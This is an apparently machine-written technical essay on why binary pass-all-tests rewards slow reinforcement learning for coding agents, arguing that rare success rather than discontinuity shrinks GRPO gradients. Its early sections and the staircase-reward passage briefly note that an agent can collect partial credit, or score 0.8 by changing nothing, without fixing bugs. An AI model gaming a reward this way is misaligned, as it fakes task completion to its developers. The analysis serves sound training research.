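# Binary Success Rewards and Smooth Surrogate Rewards in Training AI Agents: Does Discontinuity Explain Sparse Gradients?

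## Binary rewards, sparse rewards and the question of smoothness

In reinforcement learning, a binary success reward is 1 for an attempt that accomplishes the whole task and 0 for any other attempt. Developers of AI agents rely on such rewards because a program can often check whether a task succeeded, even when nobody has a good measure of how close a failed attempt came. Learning from these rewards can be slow, and sometimes it never starts. A common explanation is that the reward jumps from 0 to 1 with no values in between, so it has no usable slope and the learning algorithm has no gradient to follow. The corresponding remedy is a smoother reward that rises gradually as an attempt comes closer to success.

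Someone has to design smoother rewards, some of them require considerable extra computation, and an agent can learn to collect partial credit without ever finishing the task. These drawbacks make it important to know whether the jump in a binary reward hinders learning, or whether something that usually accompanies the jump does.

### A coding agent and its reward

A software repair agent is a language model with access to tools. It receives a written report of a bug in some project, then opens files, edits them and runs commands until it submits its work. The agent's patch is the difference between the project's files before and after.

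In the standard training recipe, which *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls pass-all-test, a program then runs hidden tests on the patch. Some of these tests fail on the original project and should pass once the bug is fixed (fail-to-pass tests). The rest already pass and must keep passing (pass-to-pass tests), so a repair that breaks something else does not count. The patch earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. *SWE-Master* (2026) defines the reward the same way. The reward in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) differs only in giving −1 instead of 0 for a failure.

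The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. Here, the policy is a probability distribution over the next piece of text, and the model's adjustable parameters determine it. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, from reading the bug report to submitting the patch. Because sampling is random, eight rollouts on one bug can produce eight different patches. The verifier, here the test runner, is the program that checks a rollout and issues the reward.

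Mathematicians have a name for functions that take the values 1 and 0 in this way. The indicator function of a set A is

I(x) = 1 if x belongs to A, and I(x) = 0 if it does not.

The binary success reward is the indicator function of the set of rollouts whose patches pass every test. Xu and colleagues write it as a product, R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ, where each factor is 1 if the patch passes the corresponding test and 0 if not, so one failed test makes the reward 0. With ten hidden tests, a patch that passes nine gets the same reward as one that passes none.

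Training aims to raise the success probability p, the chance that a rollout from the current policy succeeds on the task. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write p as the sum of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the correct answers. Gradient ascent is the usual way to raise p. The gradient lists how fast p would change if each parameter alone moved, and each training step shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that raises p fastest. Computing the gradient exactly would mean going through every possible patch, so algorithms estimate it from a sample of rollouts.

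The two main ways to estimate the gradient treat the reward differently. The score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, multiplies each rollout's reward by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability and averages the results. It never differentiates the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, failures contribute zero to the average, and the update makes the sampled successes more likely. Davis and Recht compare this to supervised learning on examples the model has produced itself. A pathwise estimator differentiates through the reward and the environment to calculate how a slight change in the action would change the reward.

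### The common explanation

The plainest version of this explanation is in Verma's (2026) *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training language models with one or a few graphics processors. Verma describes a binary reward as "two flat plateaus with a cliff between them". When attempts all land on the same plateau, they receive the same score, so the algorithm has no differences to learn from and the gradient vanishes. A continuous reward turns the cliff into a ramp, and Verma advises using one wherever possible. But Verma also accepts, in the same chapter, that a binary reward is fine when the model already succeeds some of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the cliff explanation, because the cliff is just as steep for a model that succeeds on half its attempts.

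Na and Lee (2026) make a more technical version of this complaint in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*. They work on continuous control, where a robot, for example, must choose a force or an angle. In the method they start from, the policy outputs a single action, a second network (the critic) predicts the reward to come, and training follows the slope of that prediction with respect to the action. Na and Lee argue that sparse or discrete rewards leave this slope ill-defined, so they build the critic around an average over small random changes to the action, which is smooth. Their toy example gives a reward of 1 when a number between −1 and 1 falls in a narrow interval around 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The complaint about the jump has a clear meaning here because the algorithm differentiates a value function, but it is less clear what it means for algorithms that don't.

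*Maximizing the Success Probability of Policy Allocations in Online Systems* (2023) concerns how to divide users among policies so that the total outcome lands in a target set. According to the paper, a stochastic gradient method can't be used directly because the set's indicator function jumps at the set's edge. Yet the next lemma gives an exact formula for the gradient of the success probability. In that formula, the indicator is not differentiated but multiplied by a term that comes from the probability distribution. The success probability has a gradient even though the reward jumps, because the average of a function that jumps can itself be smooth.

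### Jumps, flat stretches, rare rewards and late ones

Binary success rewards tend to be discontinuous, flat, rarely nonzero, and given only at the end of an episode. The common explanation conflates these four properties, but each can occur without the others.

A reward is discontinuous if it jumps, so that at some point an arbitrarily small change in the action shifts the score by a fixed amount. It is flat over a region if every action in that region gets the same score. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, study auctions where the reward has a jump, a flat region and an ordinary slope. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder, the competing bid is 5, and the winner pays their own bid. Every bid below 5 loses and earns nothing. A bid of 5.01 earns a profit of 4.99, and the profit falls steadily as the bid rises, reaching 1 at a bid of 9. A bidder who mostly bids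 above 5 constantly receives informative scores despite the jump, so Kumar and colleagues distinguish their problem from the classical sparse-reward problem.

"Jump" is a loose description of the change in the coding agent's reward, because a patch is a string of characters rather than a point on a line. Changing one character can change the reward from 0 to 1, but whether the reward is discontinuous in the strict sense depends on which patches count as close.

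A sparse reward is zero, or some other constant value, on nearly all attempts or steps, whatever its shape. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, observe that only a handful of the studies that discuss sparse rewards define them. They propose measuring sparsity as the share of a task's possible transitions (moves from one state to the next) that give more than the base reward. This measure depends only on the task, but learning also depends on the policy. The same hidden tests might reward half of one model's rollouts and one in ten thousand of a weaker model's. The indicator function, including its jump, is identical in both cases, and only the success probability p differs.

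Delay is another separate issue. The coding agent may take a hundred steps before the test runner gives a single score, which doesn't show which steps mattered. A process reward, by contrast, credits intermediate steps separately. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the literature "often confounds" sparse and delayed rewards. With delayed rewards, actions may bring results frequently, but only later, whereas with sparse rewards the outcome hardly varies whatever the agent does. In the survey's example, an agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Reaching the reward for the first time is an exploration problem, while working out afterwards that the key mattered is a credit assignment problem.

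Researchers can vary delay and sparsity independently. *MDP Playground* (2019), a testbed of artificial tasks, treats them as separate dimensions of a task. Molinghen and Lenaerts designed an experiment that kept the density of rewards fixed and delayed each reward by zero to four steps.

| Reward | Jumps? | Flat? | Rarely nonzero? | Only at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden tests pass; the policy succeeds once in 10,000 rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
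| All hidden tests pass; the policy succeeds on half its rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of hidden tests passed (a staircase) | Yes, at every step | Between steps | No | Yes |
| Very narrow bell curve around one target action | No | Almost everywhere | In effect, yes | No |
| Profit in a single auction, for a bidder who usually wins | Yes | Below the winning bid | No | No |
| Minus the final distance from a goal | No | No | No | Yes |

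The staircase is a graded reward, which means it has values between failure and success. It has more jumps than the binary reward, yet it gives a patch that passes nine tests a higher score than one that passes three. But a high score doesn't always mean the agent made progress. Pass-to-pass tests already succeed on the original project, so if eight of the ten hidden tests are of that kind, an agent that changes nothing scores 0.8.

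The bell curve comes from *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The agent picks a number and receives a score that depends on how far that number is from a target. In the version the paper calls sparse, the score follows a bell curve, which is smooth everywhere. But ten standard deviations from the target, the curve has dropped to e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², of its peak, and its slope there is hardly more useful than a slope of zero.

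This makes it harder to test the common explanation that discontinuity causes sparse gradients. A surrogate is an objective or reward that training optimises in place of the intended one because it is easier to optimise. A smooth surrogate may speed up learning because it has no discontinuity, but it may also be less flat, nonzero more often, or available sooner. Separating these possible causes requires a comparison that changes one property and holds the others fixed.

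### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models on verifiable tasks, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a score-function method. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same task and scores each one against the group's average. The result is the rollout's advantage:

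Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The update raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a solution that makes a mistake in its last step is penalised for its good steps too.

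Suppose eight rollouts try to fix the same bug and two succeed. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages of the two successes have the same total magnitude as those of the six failures. A reward of −1 for failure instead of 0 would produce the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

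If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the reward produces no update. The same happens when all eight succeed. These are uniform groups, which Verma calls unanimous, and their frequency depends on p and the group size.

A graded reward can break the tie. If four of the eight failed patches pass six of ten tests and the other four pass eight, the mean share of tests passed is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would also be about −1 and +1 if the shares were 0.79 and 0.80, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, as long as they are large compared with the constant in the denominator. The calculation uses only the differences between sampled scores, not the slope of the reward.

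### What different kinds of evidence can show

When their assumptions hold, theorems can establish whether a gradient exists, how its size depends on p, and whether a substitute reward has the same best policy as the original. They don't determine how long a particular model will take to learn, which depends on how p changes during training.

In simulated control and robotics, researchers can run one task under two rewards, easily repeat the comparison many times, and sometimes work out the best policy in advance. But many algorithms in that field, including the one Na and Lee start from, differentiate a learned value function, so a benefit from smoothing there may not carry over to a language model trained with GRPO.

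Experiments on language models bear more directly on agents like the coding agent, if they account for how often the model succeeded before training. The budget used to compare methods also matters. Singh and colleagues object to comparing methods after an equal number of updates, because that ignores the computation a denser reward requires. In their 1,668 training runs, they gave each method the same budget of generated tokens and also compared methods at equal training time. They recorded their hypotheses beforehand and used the same training problems for both methods in each comparison, so neither had an easier set.

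The result of comparing two rewards can also depend on the measure. An agent trained on the share of tests passed may raise that share without fixing more bugs, so a fair comparison uses binary success on new tasks, whichever reward each agent was trained on. Researchers often report binary success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts succeeds.

Reports from large training runs cover models and tasks that small experiments cannot, and they show which rewards developers chose when the stakes were high. They are weaker evidence of what caused an improvement, because a developer who changes the data, the model and the reward together cannot tell how much the reward contributed without a second run that differs only in the reward.

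## When an indicator function is continuous, and why its average is smooth

Most indicator functions are discontinuous, but training optimizes the success probability p, which is the indicator's average over rollouts and can still be smooth. Whether an algorithm can use that smoothness depends on how it estimates the gradient.

### The condition for continuity

A function is continuous at a point x if we can keep its values as close as we like to its value at x by keeping the input close enough to x. A set is open if, for each of its points, all sufficiently close points also belong to the set. A set is closed if the points outside it form an open set.

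The indicator of a set A is continuous exactly when A is both open and closed. If the indicator is continuous and x is a point in A, then the indicator is within ½ of 1 at all points close enough to x. Since its only possible values are 0 and 1, it equals 1 at these points, so they belong to A and A is open. The same argument at a point outside A shows that the complement is open, so A is closed. Conversely, if A and its complement are both open, every point has a neighbourhood where the indicator is constant, so the indicator is continuous.

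A space is connected if it is not the union of two disjoint, non-empty open sets. A set with a continuous indicator is both open and closed, so the set and its complement would split the space in this way unless one of them were empty. On a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space therefore have continuous indicators. The real line is connected, and so is the range of forces a motor can apply. If some forces succeed at a task and others fail, the binary reward must jump somewhere in that range, however the designer defines success.

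Being a connected component, meaning a connected piece of the space that no larger connected piece contains, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a set to have a continuous indicator, although the condition is commonly stated that way. In a space made of three separate intervals, [0, 1], [2, 3] and [4, 5], the union of the first and last is not connected, but its indicator is continuous because every point in it is at least 1 away from the middle interval. In the space of rational numbers, every component is a single point, since an irrational number lies between any two rationals. But the indicator of the component {0} is discontinuous, because it is 1 at 0 and 0 at ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which come arbitrarily close to 0. A connected set that isn't a component can also have a discontinuous indicator. For example, the interval [0, 1] is a connected part of the real line, and its indicator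 jumps at both ends.

### Token strings and model parameters

The coding agent's output is a string of tokens. One measure of the distance between two strings is the fewest single-token edits that turn one into the other. Different strings are then at least 1 apart, so no other string is within ½ of a given string. Every set of strings is therefore open, and so is its complement, which makes every indicator function on this discrete space continuous. If strings have a maximum length, any other distance gives the same result, because there are finitely many strings and so there is a smallest distance between different ones.

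Strictly speaking, the pass-all-tests reward is a continuous function of the patch. This doesn't help learning, since a reward that gave every patch a random score would be continuous too, but it means any harmful jump must be elsewhere. Training changes the model's parameters, which can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, so the relevant question is whether success depends smoothly on them.

Whether average success varies smoothly with the model's parameters depends on how the model chooses tokens. At each position, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. A small change in the parameters moves the logits slightly, but the output stays the same until another token ties for the highest logit. If the environment is deterministic,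 success is therefore constant over whole regions of parameter space and can jump only at their borders. Under sampling, the same small change shifts the probability of every token.

Suppose a task needs a one-token answer and the vocabulary has two tokens, the right one with logit θ and the wrong one with logit 0. Greedy decoding fails when θ is below 0 and succeeds when it is above. Sampling succeeds with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), whose slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). At θ = −0.1, greedy decoding has a success rate of 0 and a slope of 0, while sampling has a success rate of 47.5% and a slope of 0.249.

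The same contrast holds for full-sized models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer's final internal state is a real-analytic function of its parameters. Such a function has derivatives of every order and equals a power series near each point. The theorem assumes a limited context length and a real-analytic activation function, such as GELU or tanh. The token probabilities computed from the internal state are also real-analytic because, as *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes, the softmax divides by a number that is always positive. A rollout's probability is the product of its token probabilities and factors for the tools' replies that don't depend on the parameters. If there are finitely many possible rollouts, p is a finite sum of such products, so it is real-analytic too.

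Nikolaou and colleagues argue that different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state, and their reasoning also applies to greedy decoding. The difference between two logits is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so unless the logits are always equal, they tie only on a set of parameters with zero volume. Greedy success therefore has a gradient of exactly zero at almost every parameter setting.

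The smoothness of p has exceptions. The theorem excludes quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid, and activation functions with kinks, although these give p kinks but no jumps. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through the few sub-networks that score highest, and p can jump where that selection changes. A smoother reward would not remove those jumps, because they come from the model.

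As with the narrow bell curve, a smooth function can still have nearly flat regions. In the two-token example, p and its slope are both about 0.000045 at θ = −10. Expected reward is also flat at the other extreme. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is the same for every policy that always succeeds, whether the policy repeats one correct answer or spreads over many. This matters for the variety of answers, but the success rate can't rise any further.

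### The gradient of a success probability

Let R(y) be the reward of rollout y, either 1 or 0, and let π_θ(y) be the probability that the policy with parameters θ produces it. The expected value of a binary reward is the probability of success, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets out:

p(θ) = Σ_y R(y) π_θ(y)

The parameters affect how often the model writes a given patch, but not whether that patch passes the tests. R(y) is therefore a constant in this sum, and only the probabilities need differentiating:

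∇p(θ) = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y)

The next step rewrites the sum as an average over sampled rollouts. By the chain rule, ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇π_θ(y) / π_θ(y), so ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y). Substituting this gives

∇p(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

where E is the average over rollouts sampled from the policy. Statisticians call ∇log π_θ(y) the score, which gives the score-function estimator its name. In the two-token example, the right token's score is 1 − p and the wrong token's is −p. The average of reward times score is p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p) = p(1 − p), which matches the slope found directly.

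In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) express the same result as a covariance. The gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the score because the score always averages to zero, which follows from probabilities adding up to 1 whatever the parameters are. This covariance is zero if every rollout gets the same reward, but it can be nonzero if the reward varies, whether in jumps or smoothly.

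With infinitely many outcomes, the sum becomes an integral, and exchanging it with the derivative requires some conditions. Mohamed and colleagues require the policy's probability density to be differentiable in the parameters, along with a bound that keeps the integral finite. They do not require the reward to be continuous. In their example of a failure, the reward is smooth, f(x) = x, and x is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and θ. The average is θ/2, so the true gradient is ½, but the score-function formula gives −½. The formula fails because the density drops abruptly to zero at θ, and this edge moves as θ changes. A softmax policy has no such edge because it gives every token some probability. Sampling from only the k most likely tokens creates such an edge, since a small change in the parameters can drop a token from the top k.

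### The gradient as an integral over the boundary

When actions are continuous, the same gradient has a geometric form. Suppose the policy's action is x = θ + noise, where the noise has a Gaussian density q, and the attempt succeeds if x lands in a set A. The ordinary derivative of A's indicator is zero inside and outside A and doesn't exist on the boundary.

Mathematicians extend differentiation to functions with jumps by fixing how the derivative behaves inside an integral. The distributional derivative of a function is whatever makes integration by parts work with every smooth function g that is zero outside a bounded region. For a step H that rises from 0 to 1 at c,

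∫ H′(x) g(x) dx = −∫ H(x) g′(x) dx = −∫_c^∞ g′(x) dx = g(c)

So H′ picks out the value of g at the jump. H′ is the Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at c with total area 1. In several dimensions, the derivative of an indicator lies entirely on the boundary of its set and points inward.

The success probability is p(θ) = ∫_A q(x − θ) dx. Here the derivative falls on the smooth density, and if the boundary is reasonably regular, the divergence theorem turns the integral over A into an integral over its boundary ∂A:

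∇p(θ) = −∫_A ∇ₓq(x − θ) dx = −∫_∂A q(x − θ) n(x) dS

In this formula, n(x) is the unit vector pointing straight out of A at x, and dS is a small piece of the boundary. Each piece contributes a vector pointing into A, weighted by how likely the noise is to land near that piece.

If A is the interval from 3 to 4, θ = 0 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the gradient is q(3) − q(4), or 0.0044 − 0.0001 = 0.0043. The whole gradient comes from the reward's jumps at the two edges. The jump at 3 contributes a positive term, which increases θ, and the jump at 4 contributes a much smaller negative term. At θ = 3.5 the two terms cancel, because that value of θ maximizes the average reward.

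### A threshold at three distances

In the simplest case, the success region has a single edge, and an attempt succeeds if the action is at least c. The noise again has standard deviation 1, and the average action θ falls short of c by d = c − θ. Then p is the probability that the noise exceeds d, and the gradient of p is the noise density at d, e^(−d²/2) / √(2π).

| Distance to threshold | Success probability | Gradient | Average rollouts per success |
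|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.242 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0044 | 740 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 million |

The reward has the same jump in every row, but the gradient falls by a factor of about 160,000 from the first row to the last.

If we replace the step in this example with an S-shaped curve, Φ((x − c)/τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and τ sets the curve's width, the expected reward becomes Φ(−d/√(1 + τ²)). Keeping the binary reward and increasing the noise's standard deviation to √(1 + τ²) gives the same value. At a distance of 5, a narrow curve with τ = 0.1 removes the discontinuity but raises the gradient only from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. With τ = 5, the gradient rises to 0.048. The larger gradient comes from spreading the reward over a wide range of actions, and continuity alone adds almost nothing.

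*Maximizing the Success Probability of Policy Allocations in Online Systems* reports an experiment that fits this account. The task was to find the allocation that maximizes the probability of a total outcome, modelled as Gaussian, exceeding a threshold. The researchers tested two versions with the same average outcomes, but one had ten times the standard deviation of the other. With the larger spread, gradient ascent matched an exhaustive search over allocations that give each group of users a single policy. With the smaller spread, its performance dropped once the threshold passed 6, because the starting allocation's success probability was effectively zero and the updates stopped. By the paper's figures, a threshold of 6 is about 0.7 standard deviations above the starting average with the larger spread and about 7 with the smaller. The algorithm differentiated a smooth formula for the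 success probability rather than the indicator, so a discontinuity can't explain why it stalled. The paper proposes starting from a better allocation or trying several random ones.

### Why the pathwise estimator returns zero

The pathwise estimator holds the noise fixed and differentiates each rollout's reward with respect to θ. In the threshold example, a tiny change in θ leaves the reward unchanged unless the action is exactly at the threshold, which happens with probability zero. Every rollout therefore gives a derivative of 0, and so does the average of any number of rollouts. The true gradient at a distance of 1 is 0.242, so the estimator is biased.

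The error comes from differentiating each rollout's reward before averaging. Suppose we raise θ by a small amount h and divide the change in reward by h. The result is 1/h if the noise lands in a strip of width h just short of the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The chance of landing in the strip is about 0.242h, so the average is about 0.242 however small h becomes. But for any one rollout, the result is 0 once h is small enough. The pathwise estimator lets h shrink to zero for each rollout before averaging, so it loses the strip's entire contribution.

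Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021), in *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a general version for functions of one variable. When a function has a jump, the average of sampled derivatives misses the true gradient by the height of the jump times the noise density there. A binary reward is flat everywhere else, so the average misses the whole gradient. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, warn that the estimates are then all identical, so their sample variance is zero, which an engineer could easily mistake for high precision.

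The bias remains when the function has slopes as well as jumps. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) gives an example from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. The objective combines a smooth term with a jump at zero, and its true gradient is −θ − 10.5 q(θ), where q is the standard Gaussian density. The pathwise estimator gives only −θ, so it would settle at θ = 0, where the true gradient is about −4.2. The optimum is near θ = −1.45.

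Some methods correct the pathwise estimator exactly without changing the objective. Lee and colleagues use the pathwise estimator inside each smooth region and estimate the boundary integral separately by sampling points on the boundary. The same problem arises in computer graphics because the light reaching a pixel changes abruptly at the edges of objects. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) describes methods that sample those edges and others that change variables so that the edges stay fixed as the parameter changes.

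*Conditional Monte Carlo* (Feng and Liu, 2016) describes another repair, which uses a formula to average out part of the randomness before differentiating. Suppose an indicator records whether the sum of two random numbers stays below a limit. With the first number fixed, the indicator's average is the probability that the second is less than the limit minus the first. This probability varies continuously with the limit. Such methods need a mathematical description of the boundary or the randomness, which nobody has for a suite of software tests.

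### Steep ramps and finite samples

Replacing the step with a steep continuous ramp may not be enough. Suh and colleagues consider this replacement because many physics simulators already use it. Friction changes abruptly when an object starts to slide, and simulators often approximate the change with a narrow ramp.

A ramp of width 0.001, centred on a threshold at a distance of 1 from the average action, has a slope of 1,000 within that width and 0 elsewhere. A rollout lands on the ramp with a probability of about 0.000242, so the average slope is the correct 0.242 and the pathwise estimator is now unbiased. But about 79% of the time, a batch of 1,000 rollouts misses the ramp and the estimate is exactly zero. If one rollout lands on it, the estimate is 1, about four times too large. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because an estimator that is right on average looks biased in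 almost any sample of practical size. A steep sigmoid behaves the same way, except that it gives negligible values instead of exact zeros.

The variance of a single rollout's estimate is about 242 here, and it doubles each time the ramp's width halves. The score-function estimator on the original step has a variance of 0.34. When the reward changes gently, the pathwise estimator often has the lower variance. Mohamed and colleagues cite a bound on its variance in terms of the square of the reward's steepest slope, which doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Smoothing can therefore help a pathwise method considerably, but only if the ramp is wide enough for rollouts to land on it regularly.

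### Which methods the jump harms

The harm is clearest for methods that differentiate the reward or a simulator directly, and later experiments in simulated control measure its size. It can also extend to methods that follow the slope of a learned critic, such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the kind of algorithm Na and Lee set out to improve.

Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, analyse deterministic environments where the only reward comes at the end. The critic's correct prediction then depends on how many steps remain until the reward. Because this is a whole number, the prediction is piecewise constant as a function of the action. Its slope is zero between jumps, so the policy gets no gradient there.

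Matheron and colleagues use a very easy test task, in which the agent starts on a line and succeeds by taking any step to the left. With 10% of actions chosen at random, the agent found the reward regularly, yet about 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. Even giving the algorithm experience from an optimal policy did not help the stuck runs. This shows that a binary reward can block learning even when successes are not rare, if the algorithm learns only from the critic's slope. A neural network can't represent a perfect staircase, and its small errors sometimes let the policy escape. But Matheron and colleagues point out that far from the steps, the remaining slopes give little information about where the better actions are.

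REINFORCE and GRPO avoid this problem because they sample actions and use only the value of the reward. Davis and Recht show that, for a binary reward, the average GRPO update on a task is the gradient of p multiplied by a positive number that depends on p and the group size. The average update therefore points in the direction that raises p fastest, even though the reward jumps. Their analysis covers the basic update, without the extra terms and limits that many implementations add.

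The score-function estimate is right on average, but it is zero for any batch with no successes. At a distance of 5 from the threshold, 99.97% of batches of 1,000 rollouts have no successes.

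## Theorems on how the learning signal shrinks with the success rate

Apart from the exceptions already described, the success probability p is a smooth function of a language model's parameters, so score-function methods such as GRPO have a gradient to estimate. But when success is rare, the gradient is small, and most rollouts contribute nothing to estimating it.

### The gradient and the variance of the reward

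Let s be the score of a rollout, ∇log π_θ(y). The score averages to zero, so subtracting the constant p from the reward leaves the gradient unchanged:

∇p = E[(R − p) s]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. R is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the root mean square of R − p is √(p(1 − p)), which is the reward's standard deviation. Therefore

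‖∇p‖ ≤ √(p(1 − p)) × √E[‖s‖²]

The gradient is at most half the typical size of the score when the success rate p is 0.5, a tenth when p is 0.01, and a thousandth when p is one in a million. The derivation does not depend on whether the reward is continuous.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) derives a version of this bound that doesn't depend on how the model's parameters are scaled. If an update changes the policy by a small amount δ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), then to a first approximation p rises by at most √(2δp(1 − p)). With δ = 0.0001, p can rise from 50% to at most about 50.7%, or from 1% to at most about 1.14%.

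An exact formula comes from Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training language models on rewards that a program can check. If s₊ is the average score among successful rollouts and s₋ the average among failures, then

∇p = p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋)

Suk and Duan call s₊ − s₋ the gradient gap. It measures how differently the parameters affect the probabilities of successes and failures. If no score is longer than G, the gap is at most 2G and the gradient is at most 2G p(1 − p). This limit is much tighter than the square root when successes are rare. At p = 0.01, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, while its square root is about 0.1.

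In the earlier threshold example, when the distance to the threshold grew from 3 to 5, p fell by a factor of about 4,700 and the gradient gap rose from 3.3 to 5.2. The gradient therefore shrank because success became rarer, even though the contrast between successes and failures became a little sharper.

In the two-token example, the two tokens' scores always differ by 1, so the gap is 1 and the gradient is p(1 − p), as before. If training followed this gradient exactly, with no sampling noise and a learning rate of 1, the logit would move at a rate of p(1 − p), and p would grow at a rate of p²(1 − p)². Learning would still be slow, with p taking about 13 units of time to reach 0.5 from 0.1, 108 from 0.01 and 1,013 from 0.001.

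A larger learning rate can compensate only up to a point. Suk and Duan construct a problem where every update points in a direction that raises p, but a constant step size that is too large for the gap drives p to zero. Another option is to change the objective so that rare successes count for more. For example, the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)) is the gap itself, without the factor p(1 − p).

### How many rollouts an estimate needs

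Training has to estimate the gradient from samples, and rare success makes this harder too. In the two-token example, one rollout's estimate is R × s. It equals 1 − p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

mean = p(1 − p)

second moment (the average of the square) = p(1 − p)²

The squared mean divided by the second moment is p²(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)²) = p. This ratio would be 1 if every rollout gave the same estimate. At p = 0.01 it is 0.01, because 99 rollouts in 100 give an estimate of zero and the remaining one gives an estimate 100 times the mean.

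Averaging N rollouts divides the variance by N. The standard error falls to the size of the gradient when N = (1 − p)/p, which is about 1/p for small p. A task that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts therefore needs around 10,000 rollouts for even a crude estimate.

Subtracting p from the reward, as GRPO approximately does with the group average, greatly reduces the noise when successes and failures are both common. The ratio becomes p(1 − p)/(1 − 3p + 3p²). At p = 0.5 this is 1, so every rollout gives the same estimate. But at p = 0.01 it is 0.0102, hardly better than without the subtraction.

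### Groups in which every rollout fails

When success is rare, many GRPO groups are uniform. For G independent rollouts, each with success rate p, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of a uniform group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where pᴳ is the chance that all succeed and (1 − p)ᴳ is the chance that all fail.

| Success probability | Chance that all eight rollouts fail | Information in one outcome |
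|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |

With groups of eight, half of all groups are uniform when p is about 0.083. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies models that had too much supervised training beforehand and puts the share of uniform groups at 85% at the worst point of training. *Goldilocks RL* argues for choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty, because uniform groups are rarest at p = 0.5.

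GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets some of this loss, but only in groups that contain a success. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, however small p is. When p is far below 1/8, the share of groups with a success is proportional to p, so the average update also shrinks in proportion to p. In larger groups, it is less likely that every rollout receives the same reward, but these groups require more compute, and the model still needs 1/p rollouts on average for each success.

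The last column of the table gives the entropy of the outcome, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is the average information gained from seeing whether a rollout succeeded, and it limits how much a learner can find out from the reward. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits but occurs on average once in 100 rollouts. Each failure carries about 0.014 bits, because it was almost certain.

### Reward spread matters for smooth rewards too

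A smooth reward can have the same problem if the model's likely outputs all receive nearly the same score. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved this for any reward between −1 and 1, whether continuous or not. If V is the expected reward on one input and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs, then

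‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

L is the maximum output length in tokens, and γ is the largest factor by which a small parameter change can move the logits. The covariance argument gives a tighter bound from the same quantities. The norm of a softmax model's score is at most √2Lγ, so the norm of the gradient is at most √2Lγσ.

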